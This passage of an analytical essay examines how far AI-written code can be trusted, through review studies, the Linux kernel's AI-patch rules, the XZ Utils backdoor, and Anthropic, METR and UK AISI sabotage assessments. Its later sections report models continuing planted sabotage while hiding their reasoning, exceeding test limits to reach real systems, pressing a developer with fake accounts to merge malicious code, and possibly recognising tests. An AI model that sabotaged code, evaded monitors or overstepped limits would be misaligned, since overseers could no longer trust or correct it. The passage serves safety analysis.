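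It is more accurate to treat writing and releasing as two tasks, each with its own level of trust. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) offers a practical way to do this, describing a delegated task by its goal, context, scope, permission, budget, acceptance, stop and handoff. The last three cover when the work is good enough, when to halt and who takes over. To write the date repair, an agent needs permission to edit a copy of the library, and acceptance means passing the tests. To release it, the agent needs permission to publish under the library's name. Acceptance might then require trying the new version in several programs that depend on it, and the handoff would name somebody to answer bug reports. An agent could do both jobs, but success at the first wouldn't entitle it to do the second. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want stricter limits on authority for tasks whose effects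 are hard to undo.

Separating the tasks also has drawbacks. Following two sets of rules for a four-line repair may take longer than the repair itself. Writing and releasing also can't be fully separated when an agent edits the script that publishes new versions, because the edit changes how every later release happens. And a careful release can't make up for every mistake in the code. A staged rollout in March 2026, for example, won't reveal the leap-day fault. The separation helps most when the person or system in charge of the release has information that the writing agent lacked, such as which programs call the function and whether their owners can go back to the old version.

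### Six kinds of coding job

Jobs that look similar inside a sandbox differ a lot in how much trust is needed to release their code. The entries below assume a well-configured sandbox and typical uses.

| Job | What the agent can touch | How long it works | What the result can do | Checking before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway analysis script | A copy of the data | One session | Produce a table or chart, then stop | Easy to recalculate a sample, if anybody bothers |
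| Internal tool | Project files, perhaps test accounts | A few sessions | Whatever its staff accounts allow, mostly within one organisation | Partial; colleagues can try it first |
| Web service | Project files and invented user data | Many sessions over the service's life | Affect every user and store wrong data | Partial; real traffic is hard to imitate |
| Cryptographic library | Project files only | One or more sessions | Expose secrets in any program that uses it | Good for correct outputs, weaker for leaks through timing |
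| Device firmware | Project files and a simulated device | Many sessions | Control or disable hardware, some of which never gets updates | Partial; sample devices differ from those in use |
| Unchangeable smart contract | Project files and a private test blockchain | A few sessions | Hold and pay out money with no later repair | Good for small contracts with exact rules, weaker for dealings with other contracts |

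The columns for access and time differ little from row to row, although they describe most of what a sandbox controls. Most of the risk depends on the other two columns, which don't always vary together. The cryptographic library is among the easiest to check, because its authors can compare outputs with published examples, yet a single mistake could affect thousands of programs. A throwaway script can do almost nothing by itself, but a manager may close a factory based on its chart. If a colleague schedules the script to run every Monday instead of throwing it away, it no longer belongs in this row, because it has become an internal tool that nobody has reviewed as one.

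Firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and pacemakers, can be hard to replace even when its maker has a fix ready. A faulty update may stop the device from receiving the next one. Some smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, can't be edited after release, so a pricing error like Moonwell's, which took five days to correct, would be permanent.

Even then, the author can limit the effects in advance. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* recommends using fixed, predictable mechanisms to limit unacceptable consequences, whatever agents do around them. For example, a contract might reject any deposit that would bring its total holdings above $10,000. A fault elsewhere in the code could then lose depositors at most $10,000, provided the few lines enforcing the cap are correct and no other code can bypass them.

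## What review before merging can and cannot establish

On most projects, whoever reviews a change before it merges has to check that the lines enforcing a cap like that are correct. "A human approved it" then becomes the usual reason for trusting the code, but the phrase can mean several things because review has more than one purpose.

A reviewer looks for faults and also learns how the code works, so somebody besides the author could repair it. Approval makes a person answerable for the change. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft in 2013 and found that developers mainly wanted it to catch defects, but it caught fewer than they expected and did more to share knowledge.

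A recorded approval proves only that somebody with permission accepted the change. That is enough for finding out whom to call when payroll goes wrong. But a hospital deciding whether to install an update is relying on the reviewer to have searched for faults, and the approval doesn't show how long the reviewer looked or what they looked for.

The second purpose becomes more important when an agent writes the code, because if the maintainer approves four lines unread, nobody has understood them. When a person writes the code, at least the author understood it once, even if a colleague approves it without reading it.

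### Experiments with known flaws

The classic experiments on how well people find security flaws predate coding agents and used human-written code. In a 2013 study, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't reliably better at finding them. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

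In a larger experiment in 2021, Larissa Braz and colleagues asked 146 developers to review a change that failed to check its input properly, a common and well-known flaw. Those who missed it got a warning that the code contained a vulnerability and a chance to look again. Even then, 60 of the 146 didn't find it.

In a 2022 follow-up with 150 participants, asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability. Adding a security checklist didn't significantly improve the result, even when the researchers tailored it to the change.

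These rates don't transfer directly to a working team. Participants in an experiment don't know the project, which makes their job harder, but they also don't have other requests waiting, which makes it easier. The eightfold difference is probably more useful, because it suggests that a reviewer's detection rate depends heavily on what they have in mind while reading. A maintainer who checks that the date function now handles 31 January may approve it in a minute, while one who asks which other dates are unusual has a good chance of thinking of 29 February.

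### What gets through review now

In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) examined what maintainers do with pull requests from coding agents. They started with 33,596 pull requests that five agents had opened before August 2025 on GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. They used a keyword search and then a check with an AI model to narrow these to 675 that concerned security, such as fixes for known vulnerabilities. They then ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on each project with and without the proposed change.

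Semgrep flagged at least one new issue in 104 of the 675 requests, or 15.4%. The percentages that Rabbi and colleagues give for each agent imply these totals by outcome:

| Outcome | Pull requests | With a flagged issue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 | 14.4% |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 | 13.2% |
| Still open | 102 | 24 | 23.5% |

Among the requests that had reached a decision, maintainers merged 64% of those flagged for these issues and 61% of those without a flag, a difference small enough to be chance. If review were filtering out these issues, the merge rate should be lower for flagged requests.

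Reviewers look somewhat better if we count individual issues. The request with the most flags, 109, was not merged. Of the 306 flags for inefficient text-matching patterns, which can make a program hang on certain inputs, 289 were in rejected requests from GitHub Copilot. But at least 57 of the 87 path traversal flags, which mark code that might let someone reach files outside the intended folder, were in merged requests. Reviewers may be better at stopping a change with dozens of problems than one with two or three.

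Even that is uncertain, because requests are often rejected for reasons unrelated to faults. Maintainers closed 38.8% of the rejected requests without giving a reason, 12.3% lapsed through inactivity, and only 10.5% were rejected for introducing bugs or breaking other code. In a statistical model of acceptance, the odds of merging were about ten times as high for a requester whose earlier requests had all succeeded as for one whose requests had all failed. Requests that included test code had about half the odds of being merged of those that didn't, which would be surprising if reviewers were mainly looking for evidence that code works.

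The study has serious limits. Semgrep misses real flaws and raises false alarms, so some reviewers who merged a flagged change may have looked at the line and correctly judged it harmless. The study has no matched set of human-written requests for comparison. It also covers agents from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. The figures do establish that a merge was weak evidence that a standard scanner would find nothing.

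*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with human-written code, though for a different kind of code. The researchers searched GitHub for comments in which developers credited code to a tool such as ChatGPT, then worked out which function or file each comment referred to. They matched 36,855 AI-credited functions and similar units with 65,391 human-written ones from the same projects, in the same languages and usually of similar length. The human code dated from before each project's first known use of AI.

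CodeQL, another static analysis tool, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-generated code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. For high-risk alerts, the rates were almost the same, at 0.514 and 0.52. Much of the gap in total alerts comes from alerts about unused code, which make up 51.0% of the human total and 44.6% of the AI total. Without them, the AI code has about 16% fewer alerts than the human code, rather than 26% fewer. AI code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python.

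This result is reasonably good news about AI-generated code in real projects, but it doesn't measure review. Developers had already chosen, edited and tested the AI code, and some of it may never have had a second reader. People who label AI code in a comment may also be more careful than those who don't. The human code is always older, so general changes in programming habits could explain some of the difference.

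*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports a less favourable comparison. The code review company CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-authored code as in human-written code. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in this finding, but it could still be consistent with Mao's, because CodeRabbit examined code as it was proposed, while Mao and colleagues measured code that developers had already accepted. Review and editing could explain the difference, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that.

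Human reviewers catch problems that tests miss. Nolan also describes a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding benchmark, citing inadequate quality. Review can therefore enforce standards that nobody has written as a test, as long as the reviewer reads the code.

Mao and colleagues' data on later edits provide weak evidence about shared understanding. In the first week after a commit, AI-involved code needed about as much rework as human code. Over 30 and 90 days it received more edits, from more people, although a minority of cases accounted for most of this. A second developer first changed the code after 28 days on average, compared with 11 for human commits. This may be because colleagues were slower to take on code they hadn't understood at the start, but the data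 can't rule out other explanations, such as developers using AI mostly in parts of a project they work on alone.

### More code than reviewers can read

Suppose a company has eight reviewers who each spend two hours a day reviewing code and can read 400 lines an hour with reasonable care. Together they can review 8 × 400 × 2 = 6,400 lines a day. If engineers and their agents produce 15,000 lines a day, the reviewers can read about 43% of them. These numbers are illustrative, but a similar shortfall can develop wherever output grows faster than the number of reviewers.

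To read everything, each reviewer would have to spend almost 4.7 hours a day reviewing or read about 940 lines an hour. If neither is possible, the company must leave most of the code unread. The earlier example assumed that 2% of changes contain a harmful fault and that a reviewer catches three quarters of the faults in what they read. If reviewers read every change, one merged change in 200 has a harmful fault. If they read a random 43% of changes, they catch only 32% of all harmful faults, and the rate rises to about one in 74.

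Focusing review on the riskiest code helps. If the riskiest 43% of the code contains 80% of the harmful faults, reviewers who read only that part catch 60% of all harmful faults, and about one change in 125 still ships with one. Rabbi and colleagues recommend something similar, using quick automated checks to separate high-risk requests from the rest. But risk is hard to recognise. A four-line date repair would look safe under almost any scheme based on the size of a change, but the danger depends on what calls the function.

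Fatigue also makes the fixed catch rate optimistic. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing Linux developer, once had to go through about 6,000 patches in a weekend to decide which to include in an older version of the kernel. In a comment on Corbet's (2025) article *Supporting kernel development with large language models*, he describes answering yes or no mechanically, then realising he had done so because a patch resembled the previous one. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people there relied on AI so heavily that they had essentially stopped reviewing its code. That is one anonymous person's impression, but a team under the pressure in this example has an incentive to do the same.

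### The AI-written patch in Linux 6.15

In March 2025 Sasha Levin, a Linux developer, proposed a small clean-up of the kernel's tracing code, which records what a running system is doing. The patch, Levin's *tracing* (2025), replaced a custom hash table (a structure for fast lookups) with the kernel's standard version. Steve Rostedt, who maintains the tracing code, accepted it, and it became part of Linux 6.15. In June, Levin told a conference that a language model had written the whole patch, including its description. Levin had reviewed and tested it himself.

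Rostedt learned about the model's role from Corbet's report on the talk, published on LWN, a news site for Linux developers. On the day the report appeared, a reader noticed that the patch had the side effect of dropping the old table's "__read_mostly" marker, which causes data to be stored beside other data that the kernel often reads and rarely changes. The kernel has a variant of the standard table that would have kept the marker.

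The mistake did little or no harm, because the marker affects only speed, and another reader argued that dropping it might be an improvement for this kind of table. But the patch's description didn't mention the change, so it was almost certainly unintended. Two experts had missed it in a very short patch, and one of them, Levin, had written the standard hash table.

Rostedt, commenting on LWN as nevets (2025, *ReviewGPT*), explained that he thought Levin had written the patch, and that Levin wouldn't have removed the marker lightly without saying so. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said he would have looked deeper if he had known where the code came from. He said this in hindsight, and he might have missed the marker's removal anyway. But reviewers normally use what they know about the author to decide where to look, which is more efficient than examining every line. Rabbi and colleagues'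 finding about requesters' records fits this. The habit fails when a patch carries a trusted person's name but the code came from something with different weaknesses.

Not everyone in the discussion agreed that Levin should have disclosed the model's role. One reader said that only the patch's correctness matters, and that nobody discloses which editor they used. Levin pointed out that for more than a decade developers had submitted patches generated by older tools. Rostedt replied that those developers normally name the tool, and that he also includes the script he gave it so that others can check his work. Another reader gave what seems to me the better reason for disclosure, based on reviewing skill rather than principle. Experienced reviewers have learned to spot the mistakes that well-meaning people make, and a language model can make others.

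The kernel's developers argued about this for the rest of the year. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes proposals for several disclosure labels and a worry that contributors would submit code they couldn't explain. David Hildenbrand, a maintainer, feared that he would ask such people questions and get back whatever their chatbot answered. Al Viro, another maintainer, wanted every patch, whatever its origin, to have somebody behind it who could handle active questioning. Mark Brown encouraged openness because he expected people to use the tools without saying so under any policy.

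The resulting rules came out with Linux 7.0. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line that contributors use to certify their right to submit a patch. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Patches written with AI help should also carry an "Assisted-by" label naming the tool and model version. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Levin, who drafted the rules, promised to write them down but not to enforce them.

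In July 2026, Corbet (2026) posted a patch, *coding-assistants*, that proposed replacing the model's name in the label with "LLM", on the grounds that the name was free advertising and added little useful information. At least one maintainer was already removing the labels. The documentation in a September copy of the kernel's source uses the shorter form. Reviewers can still use the label to see which patches need a harder look, as Rostedt wanted. But they can no longer use it to find every patch by a particular model, which would be useful if that model turned out to repeat the same flaw.

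### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The company reviewed the incidents at a meeting on 10 March. The briefing note included a reference to AI-assisted changes, which someone deleted before the meeting. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

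The Financial Times reported that Amazon would respond by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). CNBC's account of the internal documents is compatible with the denial because it describes a less specific plan. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the site, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping system.

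Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code. In the one that involved an AI tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company's systems then allowed the error to spread further than it should have. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims.

The deleted reference is a reason to ask whether Amazon's public account is complete, but it appeared in a draft briefing note, not an investigation, and the note's author may have been wrong. No public evidence settles the matter. If Amazon is right, the incident shows that an engineer who acts on a model's mistaken advice can cause the same damage as a model that makes the change itself, and a rule that applies only to AI-written code wouldn't cover the engineer.

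The reported sign-off rule would have made a second person answerable, and a senior engineer is more likely to know that a wiki page is out of date. But the rule would have depended on junior engineers saying when they used AI, and it would have added work for the people with the least time to spare. Nolan cites a July 2025 survey in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time it had saved them. In the capacity example, moving all AI-assisted changes to two of the eight reviewers would cut review capacity for those changes to 1,600 lines a day.

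### AI models as reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it can read all 15,000 lines. In June 2025 Levin thought that language models were still too expensive to use for checking every kernel patch before merging. Anthropic now uses them to check every change to its own code before merging.

In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code and tested it partly on programs into which people had inserted bugs. The model caught more bugs than the human contractors OpenAI paid to review the same kind of code. For mistakes that a language model had made naturally, evaluators preferred the new model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The new model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports.

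Linux developers have used models for a related job, choosing which patches to copy into older versions. Levin's tool, AUTOSEL, has several models vote on each patch and passes it to the human maintainers if enough of the models vote for it. Tarreau built a similar system for HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic. He says that its choices match his own 98 to 99% of the time, and that a day of painful work now takes him tens of minutes. The match rate doesn't measure how well the system finds faults, because a problem that both it and Tarreau overlook counts as a match.

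A second reviewer adds most when it misses different faults from the first. Suppose a person and an AI model each miss a quarter of harmful faults. If their misses are independent, both miss only 6.25%. More generally, if each misses a share *m* and their misses have a correlation *ρ*, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If the person's and the AI reviewer's misses have a correlation of 0.5, 15.6% of harmful faults get past both. If 2% of changes contain a harmful fault, one merged change in 320 has one, compared with one in 800 if their misses were independent and one in 200 if the person reviewed alone. The AI reviewer still helps, but much less than its own catch rate suggests.

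The overlap may be worse when an AI reviews AI-written code. A model that miscalculates the smallest circle around three points when writing a program may approve the same mistake when reviewing one. Nogueira and colleagues' results for programs from the same model make this a realistic concern, although their study tested how models write code, not how they review it. Using a different model as the reviewer should help, but only partly, because programs from different models also shared faults. A reviewer can also miss, for ordinary reasons, what everybody else misses, as Copilot did with Moonwell's price change.

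An AI review can also change how a person reads a patch. In a discussion on LWN (2025), one reader suggested at least skimming the patch before opening the model's report, to avoid being too influenced by it. The reader added that experienced reviewers can quickly dismiss a nonsensical comment, while junior reviewers have to work through it. A report that finds no problems may do more harm than a confused one if it convinces the human reviewer that there is nothing left to find.

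A model can only partly replace a human reviewer for the other purposes of review. It can't take responsibility for a patch, which is why the kernel's rules require a human signature. It can help people understand code, and Tarreau sometimes reads his system's summaries to learn what a series of patches is for. But a summary of the date repair would probably describe what the code was meant to do, and whoever has to trace the wrong contract dates in 2029 will need to know what the four lines actually do.

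A company can test its AI reviewer on faults that its coding agent has already shipped. It would give the reviewer each original change, without the later repair, and count the faults the reviewer reports and the false alarms it raises on correct changes. Because the agent made these faults itself, they show more directly than planted bugs how often the reviewer misses what the agent missed. The count will still overstate the reviewer's ability if the faults found so far are easier to spot than those still undiscovered.

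## Deliberate sabotage through code that ships

Some faults go undiscovered because their author concealed them. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden function that someone deliberately places in code to give themselves or others access or control. It can do the same damage as an accidental security flaw and may look like one. But a passed test, a quiet trial period or an author's good record is weaker evidence that code is safe when the author may have meant to hide a fault.

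An accidental fault with the 1/120 daily chance used earlier has a 95% chance of appearing within 358 days. Whoever writes a backdoor, though, will choose a trigger that testing and everyday use don't produce.

Suppose that 100 of a company's 10,000 releases contain an accidental fault of this kind, and one contains a backdoor that does nothing until its author wants it to. After 358 days, about five of the accidental faults have still not appeared, and neither has the backdoor. The trial was worthwhile because it cut the number of undetected faulty releases from 101 to about six, but the backdoor's share of them rose from one in 101 to about one in six.

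Running the code on more machines exposes rare accidental bugs sooner, but it does little to expose a backdoor, because ordinary use won't happen to produce a command that only the attacker knows. The attacker can use the backdoor on every machine at once or only on one that matters.

Intent also makes some things harder for the attacker. A backdoor needs code that does something the program has no reason to do, so a reviewer who asks what a line is for may find it. The backdoor must then stay hidden from every curious user for as long as the attacker wants to keep it.

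### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of open-source tools for compressing files, including a library that many versions of Linux rely on. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project clean bug fixes and test improvements, according to BestHub's *How a Spy Infiltrated XZ Utils*. In April 2022, another user, "Jigar Kumar", pressed the maintainers to merge one of Jia Tan's patches and then to appoint another maintainer. TechTarget (2024) suggests that Kumar may have been an alias or an accomplice. By January 2023, Jia Tan could merge code without anyone else's approval. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes more than two years of diligent, effective work by Jia Tan.

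Version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor in its compression library. On several Linux distributions, the program that handles remote logins loads this library, so the backdoor ran with that program's permissions. It checked the start of each remote session for hidden commands. An attacker with the right private key could have run any command on the machine, but ordinary logins would never have triggered the backdoor.

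However, the backdoor slowed logins by about half a second on a machine running a development version of Debian. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed the delay and traced it to the new release. Duo, a security company, describes the discovery as accidental. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* dates the discovery to 28 March, 33 days after the release.

By then, several distributions had shipped the compromised package, including Fedora, Debian and openSUSE. But the stable releases of Fedora and Debian never carried it, according to the blogger antgeorge in *The XZ Utils Backdoor*, and in Fedora it reached only development and beta versions. The wait before a stable release worked rather like a staged rollout because it gave an engineer time to investigate a half-second delay, even though the first machines hadn't failed.

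In August 2025 the security company Binarly still found the XZ backdoor in a dozen Debian images, ready-made copies of the system that anyone could download. According to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, Debian's team declined to remove the images because it regarded them as historical artifacts.

Jia Tan's record was good evidence of skill but poor evidence of intent. A record helps distinguish two kinds of author only if they would have behaved differently while building it. A careless programmer would probably have made visible mistakes in two years, but a patient attacker would have sent the same useful patches as an honest volunteer. The record also earned the attacker the permission to merge that the attack needed. Rabbi and colleagues' merge figures suggest that maintainers give a record a lot of weight, which is sensible for avoiding accidents but can be exploited by an attacker.

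A coding agent may not need the two years that Jia Tan spent building trust in the XZ Utils project, because a maintainer who has used the same model on other projects may trust it on the first day. However, a model's developer can test it in ways that nobody could test Jia Tan, by giving it the same task a thousand times, varying whether anyone appears to be watching, and reading at least some of its reasoning.

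### Anthropic's pilot risk report

Anthropic used evidence of this kind in a trial assessment of its own models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report examined "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Misaligned actions serve goals the developer did not intend, so the term excludes accidental coding mistakes.

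The assessment focuses on Claude Opus 4 and covers nine pathways to harm. In the third, code backdoors, Opus 4 could insert weaknesses into Anthropic's own systems that later models would find easily but staff would not notice. A later misaligned model could then use them to get around the company's controls, perhaps after Opus 4 had been retired.

Anthropic (2025) rates this pathway as requiring few misaligned actions, but very difficult ones. The backdoor would have to make the systems much more vulnerable than they already were. It would also have to be much easier for a later model to notice than for a person. A later model far more capable than Anthropic's staff might notice almost any backdoor, but it probably wouldn't need one.

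Bowman and colleagues list three factors that lower the risk, and consider each of them moderately strong:

- Opus 4 probably had no inclination to do this. They found no consistent dangerous goals, and thought that an isolated lapse in an odd situation was unlikely to produce subtle sabotage in the right place.
- Monitoring might catch it. People watched the model as they used it, automated systems checked coding sessions afterwards, and pull requests went through further checks, which were more systematic for security-relevant code.
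- Ordinary security measures, such as limits on network traffic, might stop anyone from using a backdoor that got through.

They concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". They didn't put a number on it because they thought nobody understood the pathways well enough to agree on one.

Their case for monitoring is that catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough, since a few clear cases would lead Anthropic to restrict or retrain the model. If monitoring catches each attempt with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one of *n* attempts is

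1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 10%, monitoring has an 88% chance of catching a model that tries twenty times, but only a 10% chance of catching one that tries once. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is less reassuring about one-off actions. For backdoors, they rely on the difficulty of doing real damage in a single attempt. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones.

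After seeing unredacted drafts and some unpublished evidence, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the overall risk was very low and that the backdoor pathway contributed little to it. It mainly disagreed with the general claims supporting these conclusions. METR thought that Opus 4 could be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Training might have encouraged this. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training, but looked again and found that the pressure may have been more than negligible.

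METR also thought Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out Opus 4 recognising tests and behaving differently in them. A model might learn to recognise a test without reasoning about it in words. METR still considered serious hidden misalignment unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was so limited.

### What changed in 2026

That last reassurance weakened as the models improved. Anthropic kept code backdoors as the third pathway in its February 2026 risk report, and again in an April update for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Between those two reports, METR (2026) reviewed an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks are reasonable evidence about many kinds of misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about backdoors, which can stay dormant for longer.

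Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in the April update, Anthropic gave less weight to the good behaviour of earlier models because Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6. A model's record is weaker evidence of how a successor with different abilities will behave, even if the two share a name.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Code backdoors are still the third pathway, but Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

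Sabotage could also affect more of Anthropic's own code now, because Claude writes most of it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register increases in capability.

The argument now depends heavily on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, explains that the fact that nobody has seen models commit serious sabotage is good evidence that they haven't only if they can't act in secret.

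The cybersecurity incidents are relevant here because they went unnoticed for so long. In four tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic calls their actions misaligned but says the models were trying to solve their assigned exercises throughout. The incidents are therefore better evidence that models will overstep limits to finish a task than that they have secret aims.

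In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the critic thezvi reasonably asks why anyone should expect Anthropic to notice sabotage when it missed these incidents until a retrospective review. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a fourth, from January 2026, which the company identified only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar or greater severity. But the first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A model can write a backdoor without internet access, so the result is weak evidence that there were no backdoors.

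Outside scrutiny of the August report was also lighter than in 2025. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the publication process.

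### Tests of sabotage in safety research

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has looked for sabotage more directly. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company and has to finish a whole task without human help. The scenarios differ in the research's purpose and method, and in whether the research threatens the model's continued operation. AI graders and human reviewers then checked the transcripts for sabotage.

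The institute ran two kinds of test. In one, the model started a task from the beginning, and the testers watched for unprompted sabotage. In the other, the model took over a task halfway through. Another model had written the earlier steps, including reasoning and actions that began a sabotage attempt. The tested model could report and correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Actively continued sabotage |
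|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% |

Mythos Preview also hid more of what it was doing. When it continued a sabotage attempt and the earlier steps contained reasoning about sabotage, its output didn't match its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. Opus 4.7 is newer than Mythos Preview, so the results don't suggest a simple trend towards more sabotage.

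Finding no unprompted sabotage is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out rare cases. If we treat the 297 scenarios as independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence only that the sabotage rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, a company that merges 1,000 agent-written changes a month would merge about ten sabotaged ones. We have no reason to think the true rate is anywhere near that high.

The institute's main caveat is that every model it tested could reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment data when asked to. This doesn't show that the models notice the difference without being asked, or that they behave differently if they do. But a model that recognised the tests and avoided sabotage only during them would produce the same clean result as one that never sabotages anything. The 1% figure therefore applies only to behaviour in scenarios that the model may have recognised as tests.

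### Ordinary product code

These results carry over only partly to code like the date library. A misaligned model might have a reason to sabotage research into controlling later models, but it's hard to see what it would gain from wrong payment dates. That makes unprompted sabotage less likely in most product code. A widely used library might still be an attractive target because it reaches so many systems, as XZ Utils was.

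However, code written outside Anthropic may get less oversight. Anthropic monitors its own staff's coding sessions and network traffic, while the maintainers of a small library may see only the pull request. In its August report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models less likely than harm from its own use. But it says most catastrophic harm from internal use is "likely" to be mitigated, while harm from external use is only "somewhat likely" to be.

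The continuation tests probably transfer best, although the institute warns that models may never encounter the situations they test. Coding agents often take over half-finished work from people or other agents. If an attacker has started adding a backdoor, it matters a lot whether the next agent reports it, ignores it or finishes it.

Anthropic's ratings also cover only part of what would worry a user of the library. They concern catastrophes, so a backdoor that emptied one company's payroll account wouldn't count. The 2025 assessment leaves out cases where deliberate human wrongdoing is central. The attacker behind XZ Utils was presumably a person or a group, and someone planning a similar attack today could have an agent write the useful patches.

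As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a deployed model planting a backdoor for its own ends. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report agents covertly changing code, but only in high-stakes experimental simulations. In the nearest real event, which also happened during a test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This resembles the pressure put on the XZ maintainers.

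The UK institute ran that test, asking the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The incident makes it harder to argue that models wouldn't know how to get malicious code past a maintainer, although this was not a deployed model pursuing its own ends. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

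The lack of a public case is reassuring only to the extent that one would be expected if deployed models were planting backdoors. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that they are at 1%. If there is a 90% chance that such backdoors would have been discovered and made public by now, the lack of a case should lower that estimate to about 0.1%. If the chance of discovery is only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 0.8%.

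There are two reasons to expect sabotage to be discovered. Models write so much code that even a weak general tendency toward sabotage would produce many attempts, and less capable models would probably have made clumsy attempts first. But a model that acted only in rare circumstances would leave few examples, and a backdoor that was found might pass for a mistake. The Copilot commit that ran a system command unsafely would look the same if its author had meant to leave an opening. Jia Tan's backdoor was elaborate enough to make the intent obvious, but a missing input check is usually an accident. To show that one was deliberate, someone would need the model's reasoning from the original session or a pattern across many commits.

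Developers can partly measure how likely they are to discover sabotage. In 2025 METR recommended testing Anthropic's monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and on incidents that people had already identified. If the monitors catch nine in ten backdoors that such models plant, a year with no detections is much stronger evidence that models aren't planting them than if the monitors catch two in ten. But the measured rate will be too optimistic for a model that hides its work better than the ones used in the test.

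## Trusting the code itself through tests, proofs and checked builds

Track records, monitoring and review give only indirect evidence about code, because they concern whoever wrote or read it. A company that uses the date library would rather know that the code itself does what it should. It would then matter much less whether the code came from a careful engineer, a coding agent or Jia Tan.

### What tests, static analysis and proofs establish

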